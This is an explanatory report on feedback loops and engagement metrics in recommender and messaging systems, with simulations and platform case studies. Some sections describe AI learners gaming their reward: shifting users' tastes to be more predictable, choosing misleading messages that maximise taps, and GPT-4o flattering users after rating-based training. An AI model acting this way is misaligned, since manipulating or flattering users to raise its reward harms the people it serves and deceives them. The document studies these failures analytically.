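In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying engagement overall compared with the uncorrected one. Unsatisfying engagement fell most among people who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often. Both models used surveys, so the test measured the effect of the correction, not how much surveys improve on clicks.

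In experiments, the action being tested can also change who answers the survey. If an insistent message drives unhappy customers to delete the app before the survey arrives, average satisfaction among the rest may go up. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) proposes a way to adjust for differences in who answers between test groups. The company can limit this error by also comparing how many people in each group replied and how many left.

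Customers can use explicit controls, such as a dislike button or a "fewer messages like this" option, at any time, and they have a reason to because the controls change what the app sends. But the company can't tell whether someone who never presses "dislike" is content, hasn't noticed the button or doesn't think it will help. With a survey, it at least knows whom it asked and can study who didn't reply. The company can therefore use the controls to get the clear negative signal that the three-state learner needs, and survey randomly chosen customers to check whether the learner's inferred rewards match what people say.

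A user control can change behaviour as well as provide data about it. For example, some services let people add reminders to take a break. In their two-selves model, Kleinberg and colleagues show that these reminders could greatly shorten sessions and make people better off when the content is hard to stop watching, but would make little difference otherwise. A company that judged the reminders by time spent in the app would remove them where they help.

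A survey that asks only about the product can miss acquiescence, because a customer who gave in may like her membership well enough a month later. The app would also need to ask whether she had felt free to refuse. Even then, someone who bought the membership to stop the messages may just close the survey, or give the top rating because that is the quickest way to finish it.

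## Feedback loops between the system and its customers

Customers can react only to what the app shows them, and the app decides what to show them from earlier reactions. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which the system's choices shape the data, or the customers, from which it learns its next choices. Personalisation systems are prone to three such loops:

- In an *exposure loop*, customers can order only what they see, so an option with a lucky start keeps collecting evidence in its favour.
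- In a *taste loop*, customers come to like something, or tire of it, because the system keeps showing it.
- In a *supply loop*, the people who make the restaurants' menus, the films or the marketing messages produce more of whatever the system rewards.

### A lucky start

Suppose the food-delivery app has one slot at the top of its page. A noodle place shown there gets orders from 10% of the customers who see it, and a sushi place would get orders from 12%. The app shows each to 100 customers, and by chance the noodle place gets 13 orders and the sushi place 9. With rates this close, the weaker restaurant gets more orders in over a quarter of such trials. The app then gives the slot to the restaurant with more orders. After another 1,000 customers, the noodle place has about 113 orders and the sushi place still has 9. A model trained on these counts would put the noodle place ahead by twelve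 to one.

Steady exploration and recorded propensities correct the error. Here the app shows the sushi place to a random tenth of the next 10,000 customers:

| | Noodle place | Sushi place |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Customers who see it | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Orders | 900 | 120 |
| Orders divided by propensity | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The raw counts still favour noodles, but the weighted counts put the sushi place ahead by the right amount.

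This correction doesn't fix the other two loops. After a year at the top of the page, more people may have come to like the noodle place, so that 14% now order from it. The weighted counts would correctly be 1,400 for the noodle place and 1,200 for the sushi place, but they can't show how popular the sushi place would have become after a year in the same slot. And if the sushi place closes for lack of orders, or switches to noodles, the app can no longer explore it.

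Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, isolated the exposure loop by simulating 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one item based on personal taste and the item's position in a recommended list. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random list and with an ideal one that ranked items by how much each user would enjoy them. To measure how alike users' choices became, they paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. For example, two users who each picked 50 items, with 20 in common, would score 20 / 80, or 25%.

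When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal list, but the effect faded. When the recommenders retrained after every round, on choices they had already influenced, users kept becoming more alike but did not enjoy their choices more. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had converged most. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data made choices both more varied and more enjoyable, as the example above suggests.

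The simulation probably makes the recommenders look worse than they are, because it assumes that users already know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them and so hardly need advice. A customer looking at 200 unfamiliar restaurants has more to gain from recommendations.

### Restaurants that drop out of the data

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, October 2026) simulated the exposure loop using phone location records from four American metropolitan areas: 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit, and 8,000 in Chicago. The simulation kept the real date and length of every trip, but for each food trip a simulated recommender listed 20 venues that were within reach and not yet full, and the resident always went to one of them. The recommender retrained every week on the last four months of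 visits, for about three simulated years.

By the end of the simulation, between 21% and 71% of the venues had received no visits in the previous three months, depending on the city and the algorithm. When the recommenders trained only once, the range was 5% to 30%. Retraining accounted for between 55% and 75% of the unvisited venues for every algorithm in every city. For example, if 40% of venues went unvisited with retraining and 16% without it, retraining would account for 24 / 40, or 60%. A venue that nobody visits for four months disappears from the training data, and the recommender stops listing it. Venues in neighbourhoods with little activity were the most likely to disappear.

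These percentages are not forecasts of closures, because the simulated residents are a small sample of each city's diners and all their food trips followed recommendations. Real people also find restaurants by walking past them or hearing about them from friends, and those visits would keep many venues in the data. The comparison between retraining and training once is more informative, because both versions share these simplifications.

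In the Boston simulation, a simple ranking bonus for venues with few recent visitors cut the number of unvisited venues by 54% to 75%. It also made the recommenders up to 15% less accurate at predicting people's past visits. A company that judged the bonus on past data would reject it, because that data shows the lost accuracy but not the venues that would have survived. Matching each person's list to their own past share of less popular venues had little effect, since most people had visited few such venues.

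### Tastes that change with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) models users whose interests can change. In its simulation, a user has an interest score for each of 100 items. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of clicking on the item, a score of 1 means 73%, and −1 means 27%. For self-reinforcing items, each click raises the score by a small step, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same step. With a step of 0.01, an item with a score of 1 gains an average of 0.0046 per showing and an item with a score of −1 loses as much, so small differences in interest keep growing.

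The paper also proves a general result about a customer's interest in an item that the system never stops showing. If interest above some level always has a chance of rising, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling, the customer's interest will eventually move arbitrarily far from its starting point. If very strong interest also keeps rising on average, and very weak interest keeps falling on average, the customer's interest ends up at one extreme and never returns.

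In the simulation, the system showed five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Every method except random choice soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. Interests changed more slowly when the system had to learn them by Thompson sampling than when it knew them exactly, and more slowly still with an upper-confidence-bound method. Even random recommendations caused some drift, so exploration slowed the feedback loop but did not stop it. A steady supply of new items stopped it for both learning methods, because the system no longer had to keep repeating old ones.

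The proof is sound, but its assumption that strong interest keeps rising may not hold for people. Someone who has eaten noodles every night for a month usually wants something else.

*Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) presents a model with the opposite assumption, that enjoyment first rises with familiarity and then falls. For example, a customer might rate Ethiopian food 3 out of 10 at first, 8 after a few meals, and 4 after far too many. She has already eaten her old favourite, noodles, so often that she now rates them 4. An app that recommends Ethiopian food once records a 3 and goes back to recommending noodles. Its predictions of 3 and 4 are both correct, but it never learns that her rating of Ethiopian food would rise to 8, or that she would enjoy noodles again after a break. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the data keep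 supporting predictions that the system's own choices have made true.

The model includes two kinds of system. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that one does not distinguish familiarity from quality, and its exploration eventually falls to zero. The other accounts for familiarity but plans only a short way ahead, so it stops recommending new styles before people learn to like them. In both cases, moderate prediction errors can make users happier in the long run by giving them a break from favourites and exposing them to unfamiliar styles, but larger errors make them less happy. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model uses no data from real subscribers, and that a platform could add variety on purpose instead of relying on errors.

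Accurate recommendations can do harm whether repetition strengthens a customer's taste or wears it out. The company has to know which is happening, because a break from noodles helps only a customer who is tired of them. It could find out by randomly varying how often different customers see the same restaurant.

### When changing the customer pays

In these simulations, tastes change as a side effect. A learner whose reward covers a long period may also gain by changing them. The argument has four premises:

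1. What the system shows affects which customers stay and what they like.
2. Some customers, or some tastes, are easier to predict or satisfy and so bring in more reward.
3. The learner's training favours actions that pay off later, and its reward does not count the change in the customer as a cost.
4. The learner has enough data and capacity to find the actions that cause the change.

If all four hold, training will tend to produce a policy that changes customers, even if nobody at the company intended it. The policy doesn't need a concept of manipulation to do this, because it only has to repeat the actions that came before higher rewards.

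*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between having an incentive to change users and acting on it. The incentive is *present* if changing the users would improve the learner's score. It is *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner that does act on it *pursues* the incentive. A bandit with a 24-hour reward seems safe because its incentive to change next month's customers should stay hidden.

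The researchers tested this with a simple game. In each round, a learner could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should always keep the half point, and ordinary policy-gradient learners did. But when the researchers trained many of these learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the remaining learners often gave it up. The selection favoured learners whose earlier choices had raised their later scores, even though each was trained only on its current reward. Q-learning that put no weight on future rewards also kept giving up the half point in three of five runs. The third premise can therefore hold for a bandit trained only on immediate reward, for instance if a company runs several versions for a year and keeps the one with the best retention.

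The same selection made readers change faster on a simulated news site, where showing an article always raised interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can speed up such changes. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment removed most of the problem in the simple game but did not work well on the news site.

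Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what users gain or lose. Their simulated users drift towards tastes the system serves well, and choose more predictably with some tastes than with others. The table shows how the same recommendations score by three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

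| Policy | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by moving users towards tastes that made them predictable. Its recommendations were worth about nothing when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. It worked almost as well when the team trained the policy on a model of users fitted to logged choices, which are all a real company would have.

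Neither of the last two standards is clearly right. A customer may be glad to discover that she loves Ethiopian food, but a penalty based on her original tastes would count this change against the app. Carroll and colleagues call their measures preliminary. They also chose a setting in which the incentive would show up, and they say that nobody has measured how far real systems manipulate preferences.

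The fourth premise is the most doubtful for today's messaging systems. LinkedIn's notification learner, for example, trained on only one week of logs. The premise becomes more plausible as companies train on longer histories.

### What happens on real platforms

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a sleep campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms that gives some evidence of an exposure loop outside a simulation. For a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a small ranking boost to clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. A random tenth of users were eligible, and the boost ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign.

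The researchers think the system had little evidence that some users liked celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. The campaign's reminders were in effect a short period of exploration. They provided the missing evidence, and the system then recommended more videos of the same kind.

Random assignment makes it likely that the campaign caused the rise, but it is less clear how. The system may have learned from users' responses to the reminders, or some users may have looked for celebrity videos themselves. Stopping the system from learning from half of the people who saw a reminder would have separated these explanations. The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Only 18% of the eligible group had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2% of the others. For that difference to raise the whole group's use by 2.18%, a single clip must have raised the use of those it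 reached by about 13% of the average user's total.

Other field experiments don't show the narrowing that the simulations predict. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Netflix employees, compared a frozen version of the company's recommender with one that received every improvement made over 60 days in 2025. Among 8.5 million subscribers, the improved version moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones, though the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each title's share of plays, fell by 1.2%, and people watched 1.2% more distinct titles.

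This is good evidence that better recommendations need not favour hits, but the experiment had no group without recommendations. Both versions also came from a system that Netflix had been developing for about 20 years. The experiment therefore can't show how that system had already affected people's tastes.

The choice of comparison also matters in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment on Spotify, where some of its authors worked. One group got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and the other got the most popular podcasts among people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased listening and narrowed each person's choices, but made people's choices differ more from one another. Part of that difference between people is unsurprising, since everyone in the comparison group was shown much the same podcasts.

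Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that users' own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers on Facebook. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election that altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months. This changed what they saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes. But a later experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed.

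### Suppliers who follow the algorithm

Clementson argues that such experiments overlook the people who write the posts. These writers learn from a ranked feed which posts spread, and they write more like those. The changed posts then reach every reader, including those in an experiment's control group.

In a messaging system, the suppliers may be the company's own marketing team. Suppose the team writes five gentle and five pressing messages a month, and the bandit's report shows that the pressing ones sell more. The next month the team writes eight pressing messages, and the month after that it writes ten. The bandit can then explore all ten with perfectly recorded propensities and still learn nothing about gentle messages, because the team has stopped writing them.

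A supply loop can also be useful. If people really want more noodle places, restaurants should notice. The loop does harm when suppliers act on an error, such as a lucky early lead or a reward that counts purchases customers make by giving in. Aridor and colleagues expect better recommendations to make moderately popular titles a better investment, which could make supply more varied. The evidence in either direction is thin. Clementson's article is a commentary, and Knight's account of publishers chasing trends, which Dolan reports, comes from conversations with people in the industry.

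### Why short experiments miss slow loops

Many company tests last a few weeks, but tastes may take years to change. Suppose seeing the noodle place every day raises a customer's chance of ordering from it by 0.1 percentage points a week, starting from 10%. After four weeks the chance is 10.4%, and by the usual statistical standards the app would need about 90,000 customers in each group to detect the difference. After a year the chance is 15.2%, and about 640 customers in each group would be enough.

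A comparison at a single date can even suggest the opposite of what is happening. For example, customers who usually follow the app's suggestions might try 12 restaurants in their first year and 10 in their third, while those who rarely follow them try 9 and then 7. In either year, the followers try more restaurants, so the suggestions seem to broaden people's tastes, even though both groups' choices are narrowing. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found this kind of pattern in simulations. Stronger influence from the recommender could appear to increase the variety of each person's choices, but that variety fell over time with every recommender and dataset.

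Random assignment doesn't solve this if the groups share a system. When one model trains on everyone's behaviour, whatever it learns from the test group also changes what the control group sees, which shrinks the difference between them. Both groups also choose from the same restaurants and begin the test with tastes the old system has influenced.

To detect a taste loop, the app would have to keep a random group of customers on a separate model, trained only on their own data, for a year or more. Those customers might get worse recommendations because their model would have less data to learn from. To detect a supply loop, the app would have to randomly assign whole cities to one policy or the other, so that restaurants can respond to the policy in their own city. An app has far fewer cities than customers, so this test could detect only fairly large effects.

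## Engagement metrics that failed in deployed systems

An *engagement metric* counts what people do with a service, such as clicks, comments or minutes watched. Companies often use one as a proxy reward. Google, YouTube and Facebook have each changed course after finding that what raised a metric was bad for users or the business.

### How optimising a proxy breaks it

A proxy can correlate strongly with the target outcome across a company's past messages and still lead a learner to choose the few messages for which the proxy is wrong. Suppose 99% of the messages the food-delivery app's team might write are honest. An honest message brings between 1 and 5 orders per 100 sends, with every value in that range equally likely, and gets two taps for each order. The other 1% are misleading, such as "Your order has arrived" sent to someone who hasn't ordered. These get 15 taps per 100 sends and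 no orders. The correlation between taps and orders across all the messages is +0.81, but a learner that maximises taps would choose the misleading ones.

The app tries out a batch of messages and keeps the one with the most taps. Ignoring chance variation in the taps, the average results are:

| Messages in the batch | Chance that the winner is misleading | Orders per 100 sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.0 |
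| 5 | 5% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 18% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.03 |

Choosing the message with the most taps from a batch of five works better than picking one at random, because taps correctly identify the best honest message. A batch of 100 probably contains a misleading message, which gets the most taps and is chosen. The messages in the lower rows are no worse, but the app is choosing from a larger batch. This is *over-optimisation*, where pushing the proxy higher beyond some point lowers the target outcome. With 100 messages or more, the app would do better by choosing at random, which is a case of the surrogate paradox. A trial with a handful of messages therefore can't show that a proxy will stay safe when a program tries hundreds.

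Rewarding orders instead of taps would solve the problem here, because the app is measuring the wrong thing. That change would not help if a message sold well at first but drove customers away later, after measurement had ended. People also adapt to a metric. If the team copied the winning messages until 10% of its messages were misleading, even choosing among five would bring only 2.6 orders per 100 sends, slightly fewer than picking at random. Real cases often combine these causes.

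### Metrics that counted the wrong thing

YouTube at first recommended videos that people were likely to click on. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that people often clicked on a promising title and found that the video was something else. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change, but later decided that people don't value all the time they spend watching, and began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued", and a model predicts ratings for viewers who weren't asked. This is the company's own account, and the fall in views shows only that the change strongly affected what people watched, not that they were happier.

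*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short videos, points out that watch time depends on the length of the video and may not reflect interest. Some of that time passes before viewers realise they aren't interested. Someone who watches all of a 20-second clip, then gives up on a ten-minute video after 40 seconds, has spent twice as long on the video she abandoned.

People may also regret time they chose to spend. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) studied which social media sessions people regretted. The amount by which a session exceeded the participant's intended time predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's length did. Controlling for this overrun halved the link between length and regret. Regret was self-reported, and because the study was observational, it shows only an association. Still, the result fits the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which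 videos watched on impulse lengthen a session but leave the customer worse off.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement on Twitter with what users said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that this ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

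Overall, readers liked the ranked tweets very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

Each person rated both sets of tweets, so differences between users can't explain these results. But the researchers measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time, and did not assign anyone to use one feed or the other over time. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

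### The weight of a reply on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of mismatch. In autumn 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. They also reported how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model identified the values expressed in each post, which let the researchers compare the posts available from accounts people followed with the ones X's algorithm favoured in its ranked feed.

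They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order of the values by importance to a person matches their order by prominence in the posts, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was +0.30 for the accounts that people followed and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm amplified. The table gives the averages by party.

| Agreement with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
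|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet the code that X published in 2023 weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. With a like worth 1 and a reply worth 27, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.054, or about 0.25. A post that infuriates her, with a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55 and ranks above the photo. If she replies, the system counts the reply as interest and shows her more posts like it.

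The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The study was observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their records of individual engagement contain 961 events from 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) are replies. The difference between the parties appeared again in their replication, but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (+0.04), so the party gap is better established than the claim that the algorithm works against everyone's values. The cause of the gap is unclear. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that X may simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may engage more often with posts they disagree with.

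X did not formally respond, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. But Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote that predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait and that the company knew about the problem. In July 2026, he said, X began giving predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, which he claimed cut ragebait by about an order of magnitude. The change is sensible because it separates conversations with friends from arguments with strangers.

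OpenAI had a similar problem with a more explicit signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after adding these ratings to the reward used in training. A small live test had suggested that users liked the update, but the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the ratings had weakened the effect of the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

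### Two tests that were too short

More advertisements on a page bring in more money straight away, but they can also teach people to ignore advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this.

A short test can show a gain in revenue and miss a later loss, as in this invented example. Suppose Google shows 1,000 advertisements per 1,000 searches, people click on 5% of them, and each click earns $1, for a total of $50. Google then shows 1,500 advertisements instead. The click rate falls at once to 4% because the extra advertisements are less relevant, but revenue rises to $60. Over the following months, people learn to ignore the advertisements, the click rate falls to 3%, and revenue drops to $45.

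| Time since the increase | Click rate | Revenue per 1,000 searches | Change from $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 4.0% | $60 | +20% |
| Two weeks | 3.8% | $57 | +14% |
| Three months | 3.2% | $48 | −4% |
| Eventually | 3.0% | $45 | −10% |

The gain disappears after about 66 days. A company that ran a two-week test would adopt the change and lose money from the third month on.

Running the test for longer isn't enough on its own. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the immediate effect of a change also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. These variations can be larger than the slow change in behaviour that the test is supposed to detect, and the team found it basically impossible to remove them with a statistical model. They changed the experiment instead:

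- After a few months, both groups go back to seeing the same advertisements. In the example, the group that had always seen 1,000 still clicks on 5%, and the other group clicks on 3.75%. Since both now see the same page, the gap must come from what they saw before.
- To follow the change as it happens, the team also shows the 1,500 advertisements to a fresh random sample each day. People in this sample are used to the normal page. On any given day they see the same thing as the long-term group, so a difference in clicks measures what the long-term group has learned.

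*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports on ten tracked changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, higher or lower than before depending on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. The paper measures quality by how relevant an advertisement is and how good its landing page is.

Google responded by giving quality more weight in its advertising auction, and over two years it halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figures.

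This is the best evidence among the platform cases, because Google assigned users at random and designed the experiment to isolate slow changes. However, Google tracked people by cookies, which many people delete, so those it could follow for months may be unusual. The team replies that such a bias wouldn't explain why the quality of advertisements predicts the results. The experiments also can't detect how advertisers respond. Each study took about three months, so the team had few to use in building a model to predict long-term effects.

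When Facebook tested sending fewer notifications, the early result took longer to reverse. According to company analysts quoted in a blog post, *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, such as those a model predicted people would rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. Visits fell at first, but the analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so they kept the experiment going for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than with the usual number of notifications.

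For example, suppose a customer opens the food-delivery app ten times a month, and cutting notifications removes two of those visits. If her monthly unprompted visits then rise by 0.25 each month, her total will be down 17.5% after one month, back to ten visits after eight months, and up 10% after a year.

The Facebook result is weaker evidence than Google's because it is a company's account of its own experiment and gives no figures. Users in the test also got both fewer and better notifications, so sending fewer at random might not have worked.

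Choosing which users should get fewer notifications is also difficult. Meta (2022) explains that many active Instagram users would see the same stories without a notification, but that others may be active only because of the notifications and could gradually leave without them. In *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025), Meta says that repeated notifications about the same few creators can feel like spam and make people more likely to disable notifications altogether, so its ranking now favours variety. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the chance that a user will turn off push notifications among the system's predictions, so the company can weigh that risk when it decides whether to send a message, instead of waiting a year to see the loss in visits.

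### Posts written for the score

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. A post with 100 likes and 40 substantial comments would therefore score 1,300, more than a post with 1,000 likes and no comments. Comments were supposed to show that friends were talking to each other, but people also write long comments when they are arguing.

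According to the same documents, staff at a Polish political party told Facebook that the new ranking had led them to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. This is the party's own estimate, and there is no comparison group to show what it would have posted otherwise. If the estimate is right, this was a supply loop, in which the metric changed what the party posted.

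*The Washington Post* reported on the emoji reactions later in 2021, also from leaked documents. Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages, to zero in September 2020. Its analysts then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active as before, although some at the company had feared for years that the change would reduce engagement. The documents are internal findings that someone chose to leak, so they may not be a fair sample of what Facebook knew, but they are still useful evidence because staff didn't write them for the public.

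### The case for engagement

The evidence against engagement metrics is uneven. Google's evidence comes from randomised experiments, while Facebook's notification result comes from an experiment described without figures. The studies of Twitter and X are comparisons by outside researchers, who could not change the ranking. The reports about YouTube, Facebook's reactions and OpenAI come from the companies or from leaks. Well-known failures are also a biased sample, because a memo about a metric that worked is unlikely to be leaked.

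Engagement does contain information about what people want. Users in the study by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and Twitter's randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. Some forms of engagement also predict whether people will come back. At Pinterest, for example, rewarding later downloads and screenshots slightly raised weekly use. Most of the companies' corrections kept engagement as a signal and changed only how much each kind counted.

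Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues built each user a feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. People may therefore be more satisfied with a feed that shows them fewer opposing views. But with so few tweets to choose from, the test couldn't show whether users would have welcomed polite tweets from political opponents.

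People's stated preferences also depend on how they are asked. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that measured only choices and enjoyment would pick the first recommender, and it would lose customers if people act on what they said about using the service again.

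*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set how much weight their feed gave to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they chose and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. The results do not show that people would keep using the service for longer if they had these controls.

Companies can combine both kinds of signal. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already rank content partly by predicted survey answers and that doing so can improve retention. They also cite an experiment on Twitter in which ranking hostile posts lower did not reduce likes and shares. A company may therefore be able to give engagement less weight without losing users, as Facebook did with the angry reaction.

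In the 2020 election experiment on Facebook and Instagram, removing engagement ranking for up to three months did not significantly change how participants felt about the other political side. Some critics blame this ranking for political division, and the result is strong evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users. But the experiment changed only participants' feeds, so it would not have detected the kind of change in posts that the Polish party described. Polarisation is also a different outcome from satisfaction, so a ranking that does not polarise users may still show them many posts they would rather not see.
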